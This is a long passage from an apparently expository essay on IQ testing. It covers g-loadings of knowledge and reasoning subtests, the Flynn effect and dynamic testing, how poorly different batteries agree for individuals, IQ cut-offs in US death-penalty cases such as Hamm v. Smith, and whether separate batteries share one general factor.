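These figures are consistent with one another. In this model, a subtest's loading on g is its loading on its broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. A typical knowledge subtest therefore loads about .88 on crystallised ability (.71 divided by .81), and a typical fluid subtest loads about .67 on fluid ability (.66 divided by .99). Squaring each loading and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of reliable differences that is particular to the subtest, which is about 23% for the knowledge subtest and 56% for the fluid one. People who know many words also tend to know many facts, but a person can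 be good at completing patterns of shapes and mediocre at number series.

When a test combines several kinds of puzzle, the effects particular to each kind cancel out. The first and last rows of the table are Sarraf and colleagues' figures, and the middle rows follow from them if all the subtests of one kind are equally good.

| Measure | Correlation with g, crystallised | Correlation with g, fluid |
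|---|---|---|
| One subtest | .71 | .66 |
| Total of two subtests | .76 | .78 |
| Total of four | .78 | .86 |
| Total of twelve | .80 | .94 |
| The broad ability itself | .81 | .99 |

A designer who can include only one subtest should choose something like Vocabulary. With two subtests of each kind, as in the WAIS-5 IQ, knowledge tests and reasoning puzzles measure g about equally well, and with more than two the reasoning puzzles measure it better. These results depend on one model of one collection of data. In McGrew's analysis, crystallised ability loaded slightly higher on g than fluid reasoning, so it is unsettled which of the two broad abilities is more strongly related to g.

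The arithmetic does not explain why knowledge subtests correlate so strongly with one another. Kan and colleagues suggest that society is largely responsible. Children who process information well learn more, and their teachers and parents move them into more demanding settings that teach them a wide range of things at once. Their vocabulary, factual knowledge and arithmetic skills then improve together, and the subtests that reflect what the society teaches end up with the highest loadings on g.

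Their data on twins fit this account. In adults, the more culture-dependent subtests tended to have higher heritability (a correlation of .40). In children, the link was weaker and not significant. Heritability can be higher for culture-dependent subtests because it includes genetic differences that act through the environment. If a child with a genetic advantage in learning to read spends more time in libraries, the resulting difference in vocabulary counts towards heritability. High heritability therefore does not mean that a vocabulary test is free of cultural influence. Kan and colleagues note that their data are not enough to decide between this explanation and its rivals.

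Sarraf and colleagues propose instead that there are two general factors. One is a real cause, closely tied to fluid reasoning, and underlies a set of mental control processes that no single puzzle can cover. The other merely summarises many separate influences on knowledge, which depends on widely spread brain networks. Their further evidence is weaker than it first appears. They report that 12 knowledge subtests form a denser network than 12 reasoning subtests (97% of possible links, compared with 55%), but higher correlations make such a network denser, and the loadings already show that knowledge subtests correlate more highly. In four genetic datasets, direct genetic effects were on average only .04 larger for knowledge subtests than for reasoning subtests, and in one dataset there was no difference. The main pattern could also arise without a second general factor if subtests differ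 in how much of the variation in their scores is specific to them.

The puzzle weakens one common defence of vocabulary tests, that they belong in IQ tests because they load highly on g. If Kan and colleagues are right, the loading is high partly because schools and families teach more words to children who learn easily. The same subtest would then load much lower in a society that taught vocabulary at random.

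### Puzzles without words

One remedy is to drop the verbal questions. In the 1930s the British psychologist John Raven published the Progressive Matrices, a test made entirely of pattern puzzles like the grid of dots, to measure reasoning while relying as little as possible on language and schooling. Matrix Reasoning in the WAIS-5 descends from this test.

Scores on matrix puzzles have risen faster from one generation to the next than scores on most other tests. If the puzzles were free of culture, scores should have stayed fairly steady, because genes change slowly. Flynn reported in 1987 that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's test between 1952 and 1982. By the standards of 1982, the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80, but it is implausible that so many of those men could barely cope with daily life. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering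 nearly four million people, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated that scores worldwide rose by about 4 points a decade on fluid tests and 2 on crystallised ones.

Flynn's explanation was that modern schooling and work train people to sort things into abstract categories and look for rules in symbols, as matrix puzzles require. Vocabulary scores may have risen less because the words people need for daily life change more slowly. The gap between the two kinds of test varies. *To g or Not to g?*, a study of American twins aged 7 to 15, found gains on both. The nonverbal gains were larger by one method, and the verbal gains were slightly larger by another.

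Recent trends on matrix puzzles are also uneven. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents in which scores on a matrix test rose by about 3.5 points a decade among people with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. Scores rose among 13-year-olds and fell among 18-year-olds. Something in how young people grow up is evidently raising some scores and lowering others, which is hard to reconcile with the test being a measure of raw reasoning power.

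Practice also raises scores. A 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who took a cognitive ability test a second time gained about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points, and more if they had coaching. The order of the tasks can also affect scores. Pearson tells examiners to give Digits Forward, a simple repetition task, before Digit Sequencing, because some people who skip it score lower on the harder task, possibly from missing a step in learning what to do.

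A 4-point gain from practice changes nobody's rank if everyone practises equally, but it is unfair when some applicants have bought books of practice puzzles and others first see a matrix puzzle on the day of the test. Practice also seems to improve people's skill at the test's tasks more than their thinking in general. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues pooled 64 studies of people who took the same battery twice and found that the subtests with the highest loadings on g gained the least.

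Raven's test still has an advantage over Vocabulary for someone who does not speak the examiner's language. But a single type of puzzle is a poor replacement for an IQ battery. More than half of the reliable differences in people's scores on a typical reasoning subtest are specific to that type of puzzle. When examiners shorten Raven's test or impose a strict time limit, the result also depends more on how quickly people perceive details. A school that tested only with matrices would reward familiarity with matrices instead of vocabulary.

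### Measuring learning directly

Critics who want a test of learning ability can turn to dynamic testing, which teaches people something and measures how much they improve. In the most common design, a child takes a test, an examiner explains how such problems work, and the child takes a second version. Another design counts the hints a child needs before solving each problem. The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein made the approach well known through his work with immigrant children, whose low scores he thought reflected what nobody had yet taught them.

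The clearest results in its favour come from places where ordinary tests are unfamiliar. Sternberg's group gave schoolchildren in rural Tanzania a few minutes of instruction between two sittings of each test. Scores rose, and the children's first scores correlated only about .3 with their second. The second scores were also more closely related to results on another cognitive measure than the first scores were. For those children, a single ordinary test would have predicted poorly what they could do after a little help.

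The main difficulty is that a gain is much less reliable than the scores that produce it. If the two tests have the same spread and the same reliability r, and scores on them correlate s, then

reliability of the gain = (r − s) / (1 − s)

If the first and second scores each have a good reliability of .90 and their correlation is .80, the gain has a reliability of only .50. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what is stable about the child but keeps the chance errors in both.

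Suppose one child's score rises from 90 to 102 and another's from 100 to 105. The first child seems to learn faster, gaining 12 points compared with 5. But with a reliability of .90, the typical error is 4.7 points for each score, 6.7 for each gain, and 9.5 for the difference between the two gains. The 7-point difference is smaller than its typical error, so the examiner cannot confidently say which child learned more.

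The gain becomes more reliable if teaching changes how the children rank. If the tests' reliability, r, stays at .90 and the correlation between the two sittings, s, falls from .80 to .50, the reliability of the gain rises to .80. But the correlation may also be low because the tests are unreliable, and then the gains are no more trustworthy. The correlation of .3 in Tanzania could mean that teaching revealed hidden ability or that the first scores were mostly noise. The second scores were more closely related to the other measure, but that is consistent with both explanations.

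The gain between tests can also misrepresent how well a child learns. A very low first score often reflects bad luck as well as low ability, so low scorers tend to improve the next time even without teaching. Children who start near the top have little room to improve. Examiners can avoid some of this by using only the second score, which is more reliable than the gain, but that score depends heavily on where the child started and so resembles an ordinary test score.

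It is also unclear what the teaching improves. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues compared South African results on Raven's matrices before and after training and found that the items loaded less on g afterwards. The trained students had partly learned how matrices work. Quick progress on matrix puzzles is only indirect evidence of how quickly a child will learn fractions, which is what a school wants to know.

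Some IQ test batteries already include a more modest solution, tasks that measure how efficiently someone learns. In the Atlantis subtest of the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, the examiner teaches the child invented names for sea creatures and asks the child to point to the right one. In another subtest, Rebus, the child learns what a set of drawings mean and then reads sentences made from them. Later subtests check what the child remembers. The score is the amount learned, which avoids the problem of subtracting one score from another.

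The WAIS-5 has nothing quite like them among the subtests that count towards the IQ. Coding comes closest, since Pearson says it requires people to store and quickly retrieve newly learned associations, but it mostly measures speed. Examiners can add the Wechsler Memory Scale, which Pearson normed together with the WAIS-5 so that users can compare scores on the two. Otherwise, an IQ is an indirect estimate of how well people learn, based on how well they reason and how much they have already learned.

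That estimate is probably good for most people, because learning tasks correlate with the other subtests. It is unknown whether learning ability and reasoning also strengthen each other. A study that tested 160 Chinese primary school children three times reported this effect, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* reanalysed simulated versions of the data and judged the claim unproven.

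### When knowledge is fair evidence

One direct way to check whether IQ reflects the ability to learn is to test children and see how much they learn afterwards. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study that tested children's general ability at age 11 and compared it with their results in national exams across 25 subjects at age 16. A general factor drawn from the ability tests correlated .81 with one drawn from the exam results. That figure is corrected for measurement error, and uncorrected correlations are lower. Some of the correlation may also come from advantages, such as a quiet home or a good school, that helped at both ages. Even so, an IQ test that measured only what children had already been taught would probably not predict their later exam results so well.

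Kaufman and colleagues compared general ability on IQ batteries with general achievement in reading, writing and mathematics in two American samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The correlation averaged .83 and tended to rise with age. Ability and achievement are not identical, but when people have had broadly similar schooling, how well they do on one strongly predicts how well they do on the other.

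When people have had unequal schooling, their IQ scores are a less reliable guide to how well they learn. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, covering more than 600,000 people, estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. It used comparisons that limit the influence of prior ability, such as studies of reforms that forced some pupils to stay at school longer. A child who missed two years of school because of war or illness may therefore score several points below a classmate who would learn equally well from the same lessons. The gap would extend beyond Vocabulary, because schooling also raises scores on reasoning tests.

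Language has a larger effect on the verbal subtests. A recent immigrant to the United States who takes the WAIS-5 in English might earn average scaled scores of 10 on five subtests but only 5 on Vocabulary and Similarities. Their IQ would be about 90, and a reader couldn't tell from that number that the whole shortfall comes from two subtests. Psychologists say that a test lacks measurement invariance when people with the same underlying ability get different scores on average because they belong to different groups. An English vocabulary test lacks it between native speakers and new arrivals, so the objection to IQ tests is correct in this case.

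Some tests remove much of the language barrier. The WAIS-5 has a Nonverbal Index, which omits the subtests that require spoken explanations, and *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* describes a tablet-based reasoning test for children from many language backgrounds. But the Flynn effect shows that such tests do not remove the effects of upbringing, so an immigrant who left school at ten may still do badly on matrix puzzles.

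Whether a low vocabulary score is unfair also depends on what the examiner wants to know. If the examiner wants to predict how the immigrant will manage next term on a course taught in English, weak English vocabulary is relevant, and a test that ignored it would predict less accurately. But the same IQ of 90 is misleading as evidence of an intellectual disability, because the test counts a lack of exposure to English as a lack of ability.

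Among native speakers with similar schooling, a large vocabulary is good evidence that someone learns well, so an IQ test that devotes two of its seven subtests to vocabulary does not give memorised facts too much weight. If someone has a fluid score of 120 and a crystallised score of 90, a school learns more from seeing both scores than from any weighted average of them. The gap is also a reason to ask what that person has had the chance to learn.

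## Would another test give the same person a different IQ?

Test designers differ in how much weight they give to knowledge when calculating an IQ. The German edition of the Stanford–Binet uses ten subtests, including two on knowledge and two on reasoning with quantities. The Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales, a shorter battery, use four. Both publishers call the result an IQ and put it on the same scale, but the third common objection to IQ tests is that a person who scores 112 on one test often doesn't score 112 on another.

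### Agreement across a group and for one person

Publishers usually defend a new test by showing that it correlates highly with older tests and gives the same average. Both can be true while most individuals get different scores. Suppose five people score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on one test, and 90, 80, 100, 120 and 110 on another. Both tests average 100 and the correlation is .80, but four of the five people score ten points higher or lower on the second test.

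Two tests are exchangeable if a person would get the same score whichever one they took. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* (Grieder, Bünger and colleagues, 2021) lists this as one of five requirements for calling two scores equal. The tests must also measure the same thing and be equally reliable, their scores must convert the same way in both directions, and these conditions must hold in every subgroup of the population.

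The size of the typical disagreement follows from the correlation, r. Each score has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. The variance of the gap between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice what they share, which is 225 + 225 − 2 × 225r, or 450(1 − r). Therefore

standard deviation of the gap = 15 × √(2(1 − r))

If the gaps between people's scores on two tests follow the bell curve, the average gap, ignoring which score is higher, is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the gaps. At a correlation of .80, the standard deviation is 9.5 points, the average gap is 7.6, and about 29% of people have scores more than 10 points apart. Even at .90, which would look excellent in a test manual, the average gap is 5.4 points and about 14% of people have scores more than 10 points apart.

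### How far apart the scores are in practice

Grieder and colleagues checked how well IQ scores from the same battery agree, using three German-language batteries: the Intelligence and Development Scales (1,622 people), the Stanford–Binet (1,829) and the Reynolds scales (2,109). Each battery gives a long IQ and at least one shorter IQ that uses some of the same subtests. The predicted gaps in the table come from the formula.

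| Scores compared | Correlation | Average gap, predicted | Average gap, found | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development Scales, 14 subtests and 7 | .95 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 20 |
| Reynolds, 4 subtests and 2 | .93 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Development Scales, 7 subtests and 2 | .82 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 39 |
| Development Scales, 14 subtests and 2 | .77 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 37 |
| Stanford–Binet, 10 subtests and 2 | .76 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 38 |

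The formula predicts the average gaps well but the largest ones less well. In a sample of 1,622 with a correlation of .82, the expected widest gap was about 31 points, but the actual one was 39.

These people took both versions in one sitting with one examiner, the publisher set the norms on the same sample, and the long and short scores shared subtests. All of this favours agreement. But a two-subtest IQ is a crude measure, so the comparison does not show how closely two full batteries from different publishers agree.

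Studies of separate batteries have found gaps of a similar size. Floyd, Clark and Shadish (2008), in *The Exchangeability of IQs*, concluded that one person in four will get an IQ more than 10 points higher or lower on another battery, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of about .83. Hagmann-von Arx, Lemola and Grob (2018), in *Does IQ = IQ?*, gave five tests to 206 children aged 6 to 11. The tests correlated strongly and had nearly the same average scores, but the two scores differed significantly for 12% to 38% of the children, depending on the pair of tests.

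Bünger (2020), in *Assessments in school psychology*, compared the 95% ranges that examiners report around an IQ score when children and young people took two of seven widely used tests. The two ranges overlapped in only about 60% of cases. If both tests measured the same thing and the ranges reflected all the error, the ranges would overlap more than 99% of the time, because two scores rarely err so far in opposite directions. So the tests measure somewhat different things, or the ranges are too narrow, or both.

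A large gap between a person's two scores may also mean that the IQ is less useful for that person. Grieder and colleagues had school grades for some of the children and grouped those children by the size of their gap. In the Stanford–Binet and Reynolds samples, IQ predicted grades less well among children whose two scores were far apart. The Reynolds result rests on only 35 such children, so it is weak evidence by itself.

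### Why two tests disagree

The simplest reason two tests give the same person different IQs is chance. But full test batteries are reliable enough that chance errors within a sitting would produce an average gap of only about 3 points, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

A larger part of the difference comes from the tests' content. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?* reports that g accounts for 82–83% of the variance in the full-scale scores of three popular children's batteries. The rest comes mainly from narrower abilities and error. If two batteries had only g in common, their IQs would correlate about .82 and the average gap would be about 7 points, close to what researchers find. A child who has strong verbal skills but works slowly with a pencil will do better on a battery that asks for many spoken answers than on one full of timed copying.

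This effect depends on the combination of child and test, so adjusting the tests' averages cannot remove it. In *The exchangeability of brief intelligence tests for children with intellectual giftedness*, Irby and Floyd (2017) estimated that the interaction between child and test accounted for about a third of the variance in IQ, while the test and the examiner by themselves accounted for very little. Gifted children differ from one another less than children in general, so any source of disagreement makes up a larger share of the variance among them. Hagmann-von Arx and colleagues likewise found that the gaps did not depend on which test a child took.

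Some tests give consistently higher IQs than others, usually because of their norms. Because of the Flynn effect, the older of two tests usually gives the higher IQ, but Irby (2011), in *Exchangeability of Brief and Abbreviated Intelligence Tests*, describes an exception. The third edition of Wechsler's adult scale gave notably higher IQs than an older rival, and Flynn suspected that the Wechsler edition's norm sample was unrepresentative. In one sample, the choice between that edition and the Woodcock–Johnson battery accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in IQ, but in the other five samples Irby describes, the choice of test accounted for less than 4%.

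Examiners make mistakes too. They add up points wrongly, read the wrong row of a norm table or forget to ask a person to explain a vague answer. Irby cites three studies in which about 80% of the record forms contained at least one error that changed the IQ, and others in which two professionals scored the same answers and got IQs 6 to 17 points apart. Those studies are mostly decades old and were looking for mistakes. When Irby had two examiners score four brief tests taken by 40 college students, the scores had reliabilities of .91 to .96, but their dependability, which also counts disagreement between tests and examiners as error, was only .75.

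Tests also differ in the highest and lowest scores they can give. A bright teenager who answers nearly everything correctly on a test with easy final questions might score only 128 on it and 143 on a harder one.

### Why the gaps grow away from the average

People who get an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, because an extreme score usually reflects some luck or an unusually good or bad fit between the person and that test. If the correlation between two tests is .80, someone who scores 130 on the first can expect 124 on the second. Individual results vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of 9. The average gap between the two scores is therefore 7.2 points for people who score 100 on the first test, 8.7 for those who score 130 and 10.5 for those who score 145.

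Very high and very low scores also depend on few questions. Only a handful of items are hard enough to separate an IQ of 135 from one of 145, so one mistake can lower a score by several points. Grieder and colleagues add that g accounts for less of the difference between people with high IQs, so their scores depend more on the mix of abilities a battery tests.

Batteries of different lengths can also give different IQs to someone whose subtest scores are all equally low. Suppose a man earns a scaled score of 5 on every subtest, and subtests correlate .45 with one another. His IQ would be above 70 if calculated from two subtests (71) but below 70 if calculated from seven (66), because scoring that low on seven subtests is rarer than scoring that low on two.

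The pattern is less neat in the data. In most of Grieder and colleagues' comparisons, gaps grew towards the high end, but in two of the five they shrank towards the low end. IQ level significantly predicted the gap in only some of the comparisons.

### Why the printed range is too narrow

The range of 106 to 116 around the 70-year-old woman's IQ of 111 is based on internal consistency, which is how closely the answers within one sitting agree with one another. A poor night's sleep lowers scores throughout the test without making the answers agree less, so this range doesn't account for it. Retesting people after some weeks measures this kind of error, and the WAIS-5's retest correlation of .93 gives her a wider range of about 103 to 119.

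Even that range applies only to retaking the same test on another day. If another battery correlates .80 with the WAIS-5, her score on it has a 95% chance of falling between about 91 and 126. A psychologist who reports "106 to 116" correctly describes the error within one sitting, but a school or court is likely to read it as the range of her intelligence.

For the Stanford–Binet's ten-subtest IQ, Grieder and colleagues found that the 95% range was 6 points wide when calculated from internal consistency and 14 points wide when calculated from retest reliability. Across their five comparisons, a person's two ranges based on internal consistency overlapped for between 60.5% and 98.7% of people, and for only 28% in the IQ group with the least overlap. Ranges based on retest reliability overlapped for at least 94%. Replacing the numbers with labels such as "average" or "above average" did not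 help much, since the two scores earned the same label for only 70% to 88% of people.

The researchers also calculated internal consistency separately for each combination of age and IQ level, which made some ranges 30 points wide. These ranges are probably too wide, because people within one IQ band differ little from one another, and that lowers a reliability coefficient even if the test is just as accurate. A 30-point range is also of little use, since the one from 85 to 115 contains about two thirds of the population.

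### What a few points cost at a cut-off

For most people, an 8-point gap between tests has no consequences, because no decision depends on whether their IQ is 98 or 106. The gap matters when a decision depends on a cutoff score, and cutoffs are mostly at very high or very low scores, where the gaps between tests are largest.

Suppose a gifted programme admits children who score 130 or more on either of two IQ tests, and the tests correlate .80. Only about 43% of the children who qualify on one test would qualify on the other. Similarly, about 43% of people who score 70 or below on one test, a traditional criterion for intellectual disability, would also do so on the other.

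If a programme requires a score of 130 and looks only at a child's best result, families who can pay for repeated testing have an advantage. A child who would average 125 over many different batteries has about a 23% chance of reaching 130 on one battery and about a 54% chance of reaching it on at least one of three, even before counting any gain from practice. The programme therefore selects partly for the number of attempts.

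### Seven scores, then five, in the death-penalty cases

The most serious use of an IQ cut-off is in American death-penalty cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability but left the states to define the condition. Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the prisoner had seven valid scores between 71 and 80.

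The Court struck down Florida's rule, writing that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled*, 2026). States must treat a score as a range, and if the range reaches 70, they must also hear evidence about how the person copes with daily life. But the Court did not say how wide the range should be. With a standard error of 3 points, a score of 75 has a range of 72 to 78 at the 68% level and 69 to 81 at the 95% level, so a state would have to hear that evidence if it used the 95% level but not if it used the 68% level.

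The Court also did not say what to do when a person has several scores. The prisoner in *Moore v. Texas* (2017) had taken seven IQ tests. Six of his scores averaged 70.66, but the Texas appeals court rejected five of the seven tests as unreliable and kept only a 74 and a 78. The Supreme Court ruled that the 74 alone, with a range of 69 to 79, required the Texas judges to consider his everyday functioning.

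The question arose again in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a 1997 murder. He had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests over 35 years. Alabama required him to prove an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties in everyday life, and that both began before he turned 18. The state's expert thought he truly functioned in the low average range, while his own two experts thought his functioning was consistent with mild intellectual disability. All three had the same scores, and none used a formula to combine them. A federal judge called it a close case, weighed his school records and testimony about how he had lived, and found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed.

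The U.S. Supreme Court took *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide how courts should consider the combined effect of several IQ scores, but on 21 May it dismissed the case without answering. The vote was five to four, and the issue now stays with the states, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability Geography and a Life or Death Decision* (2026). The ABA Journal reports that the dismissal leaves in place the ruling that blocks Smith's execution.

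Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the Court was in no position to choose a method, because nobody had argued for one in the lower courts and all parties agreed that no single method was required. She thought the judge was right to consider the scores alongside the experts' opinions and the other evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with three others, replied that without clear rules a prisoner's life will depend on which expert a judge believes. He listed three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

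Alito's statistical criticism of the appeals court is partly sound. In an earlier ruling, that court had relied on the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score, which was 69 (72 minus 3). The more tests a person takes, the lower the lowest score is likely to be. If someone with a long-run average of 76 took five tests with a standard error of 3, the lowest score would be about 72.5 on average, and subtracting another 3 points gives 69.5. Under that rule, nearly anyone in the high 70s could qualify by taking enough tests. The appeals court later said it had considered all the evidence together.

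Using the highest score has the opposite bias, and Alito's argument is weaker here. He cites specialists who think higher scores are more accurate because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort can lower a score, while they see no reason for one to be too high. But practice, lucky guesses, outdated norms and examiners' mistakes can raise a score. Sotomayor quotes a specialist who calls it a "false belief" that nobody can score above their true IQ.

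The composite method shows how close Smith's case is. His average was 74.6 and his median 74, but his composite is lower than both because scoring in the mid-70s on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. The composite's distance from 100 is the sum of the five scores' distances from 100, which is −127, divided by √(5 + 20r), where r is the correlation between tests. The table assumes that every test has a standard error of 3 points, as the test on which he scored 72 did.

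| Assumed correlation between tests | Smith's composite | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| .80 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 |
| .90 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 |

Under Alito's composite method, a court could reject the claim on the scores alone only if the whole range were above 70. Whether Smith's five scores meet that condition depends on whether one assumes a correlation of .80 or .90 between tests, and .80 is closer to what researchers usually find for different batteries. The range also leaves out disagreement between tests and day-to-day variation. Accounting for these would widen it enough to include 70 in both rows. Smith's scores are therefore not enough to tell whether his IQ is above 70, which is a good reason to look at how he lived.

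In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case* that he is likely to be executed, even though experts for both the defence and the state found him ineligible for execution.

### Taking more than one test

As a remedy, Floyd and colleagues recommend considering the use of several tests for high-stakes decisions. Grieder (2021), in *Structural and Convergent Validity of Intelligence Composites*, advises using at least two, chosen to suit the person.

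Averaging scores from different tests helps because how well each test happens to suit a person partly cancels out. If single batteries correlate .80, the average of two batteries would correlate .89 with the average of two others. Rescaled to IQ points, a person's two averages would differ by 5.6 points on average, compared with 7.6 for single batteries, and 16% of people rather than 29% would have a gap of more than 10 points. With four batteries in each average, the average gap would be 4.1 points. These figures assume that the batteries are different. Repeating the same battery evens out the effect of a bad day but not the effect of the battery's content, and practice can raise later scores.

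The Stanford–Binet takes one and a half to two hours, so few schools can give every child two batteries. A school can save the second test for children near the cut-off, where it is most likely to change the decision. It should not use a two-subtest score to decide who gets a full assessment, since such scores are least trustworthy for the children the school hopes to find. Grieder and colleagues suggest at least four subtests for screening, and in their data going from seven to fourteen gained little.

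They also hope that publishers will eventually replace the broad IQ with purer tests of single abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which would be easier to match across batteries. Existing scores for single abilities do not yet support that hope. Floyd, Bergeron and colleagues (2005) compared scores for crystallised ability, visual processing, fluid reasoning and processing speed in six samples of people who had taken two or more batteries (*Are Cattell-Horn-Carroll broad ability composite scores exchangeable across batteries?*). Most of these scores were also less exchangeable than psychologists might assume.

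## If tests disagree, is there still one general ability?

Researchers calculate g from the correlations among a battery's subtests, so each battery has its own g. If batteries with different subtests give the same person different IQs, their g might differ too. There would then be no single general ability for the tests to measure.

Horn made the strongest form of this objection. He called general factors "hodgepodges" of distinct abilities, according to *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009). On his view, g resembles the average price of a basket of shopping, a real number that depends on what is in the basket. Carroll defended g but conceded part of the point. After reanalysing more than 460 data sets, he wrote that a factor of this kind is "flavored" by its ingredients.

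Spearman took the opposite position, which he called the indifference of the indicator. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* quotes him as writing that, for showing how much g a person has, "any test will do just as well as any other", provided it correlates equally highly with g. If g is a single attribute, as temperature is, then vocabulary questions and block puzzles both measure it, just as different thermometers measure temperature. A single subtest measures g only crudely, so in practice the principle applies to batteries of tests, where the choice of tasks should not matter if they are many and varied.

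If Spearman was right, the g factors from two different test batteries should have a correlation of 1, ranking people in the same order, whereas if Horn was right, the correlation should fall as the batteries' contents become less alike.

Early checks compared each test's loading on g across batteries. In 1987 Robert Thorndike inserted 17 military aptitude tests, one at a time, into six batteries of eight tests. A test's loading typically varied by only about .07 between batteries. Floyd, Shands and colleagues repeated this with 1,409 adults and found that loadings were dependable in batteries of eight tests but less so in batteries of four or two. These results show that a test's loading depends mostly on the test itself, but they do not directly show that two batteries share the same g.

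### Three batteries and 436 adults

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared the general factors from three test batteries. Its 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, came from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which also tested the twins' spouses and relatives. They took 42 tests over six days. The Comprehensive Ability Battery (14 tests) leans towards inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, while the Hawaii Battery (17 tests, including Raven's matrices) leans towards nonverbal reasoning and patterns. The original Wechsler adult scale (11 subtests) is more balanced and mostly asks for open answers, whereas the other two use multiple choice.

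The researchers first modelled each battery separately, with its own clusters of related tests and its own g above them. They then joined the three models and estimated the correlations between the three gs at .99, .99 and 1.00. A model with one g in place of three fitted the data about as well. Each battery had its own vocabulary test, and all three vocabulary tests loaded .81 or .82 on g.

To save time and avoid duplication, the study left out six tests from the Comprehensive Ability Battery, including those of originality, ideational fluency (producing many ideas) and spontaneous flexibility, which made the batteries less varied. But it added a test of divergent thinking to the Hawaii Battery, called Different Uses, in which people think of novel uses for objects. That test loaded .61 on g, almost the same as Block Design (.62). Adding the missing tests to a battery of 14 would probably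 have changed its g very little.

A more serious limit is that no battery tested music, movement or emotional skill. Visser and colleagues found that musical and bodily tests were at most weakly related to general ability. The Minnesota result therefore supports Spearman's principle for the kinds of task intelligence tests usually contain, but provides little evidence about other kinds.

### Where the agreement is weaker

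Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the study with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. This was a harder test of the claim, because the men were similar in age, their abilities varied less than usual, and the batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The g factors from the five batteries correlated at least .95 with one another, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was .77.

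The Cattell test consists of four very similar matrix tasks, so its common factor includes skill at matrices as well as general ability. That factor correlated only .85 on average with the factors from the other batteries, which leaves about 28% of its variance unrelated to their g. This fits the condition that tasks must be varied, but the condition also makes the principle harder to refute, since a defender can say that any battery with a different g is too narrow.

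That defence doesn't apply to the exceptions in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013). Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues compared full batteries that psychologists use with children, and they expected every correlation between the batteries' general factors to be above .95.

| Batteries compared | Children | Correlation between the two gs |
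|---|---|---|
| Differential Ability Scales (2nd edition) and Wechsler children's scale (4th) | 200 | .97 |
| Wechsler children's scale (3rd) and Woodcock–Johnson (3rd) | 150 | .95 |
| Differential Ability Scales (1st) and Woodcock–Johnson (3rd) | 135 | 1.00 |
| Kaufman battery (2nd) and Wechsler children's scale (3rd) | 116 | .89 |
| Kaufman battery (2nd) and Woodcock–Johnson (3rd) | 83 | .92 |

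Both low figures involve the Kaufman battery, which is not narrow, since its 14 subtests cover five broad abilities. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues suggest that the small samples may be responsible. A small sample could produce a correlation of .89 when the true figure is .95, but in both cases a model that fixed the correlation at 1.00 fitted significantly worse. Many of the same children are in both samples, so the second low result doesn't independently confirm the first. The evidence suggests that ordinary batteries measure nearly, but perhaps not exactly, the same g.

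### How much of the agreement is arithmetic?

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that two weighted sums of the same positively correlated scores will correlate close to 1 when there are many scores and all the weights are positive. For example, if ten subtests all correlate .29 with one another (the average Carroll found), a plain total and a total that counts five of the subtests double will correlate .99.

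Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues pointed out that some of the earlier evidence for a single g merely illustrates this theorem. In a 1991 study, for instance, g scores extracted from one battery by several methods correlated between .93 and .999. Every score was a weighted sum of the same tests, so high correlations were almost guaranteed. Comparing separate batteries was meant to be a better check, because they have no tests in common.

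This only partly solves the problem, because totals of different subtests also converge as batteries get longer. If every subtest correlates r with every other, both within and between batteries, two totals of n subtests each correlate

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at .29, the formula gives .62 for batteries of four subtests, .85 for batteries of 14 and .95 for batteries of 50. The formula does not depend on why the scores correlate, so it would hold equally well for AI benchmark scores.

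The figures of .99 and 1.00, however, are correlations between factors, and the model estimates those after setting aside error and whatever is specific to each subtest. In a simplified version where all subtests are equally good,

correlation between the two gs = r(AB) / √(r(A) × r(B))

Here r(A) is the average correlation between subtests from different clusters of battery A, r(B) is the same for battery B, and r(AB) is the average correlation between a subtest in A and one in B. If all three are .30, the g factors of the two batteries correlate 1.00, however short the batteries are. If r(AB) is only .25 and the other two are still .30, the g factors correlate .83.

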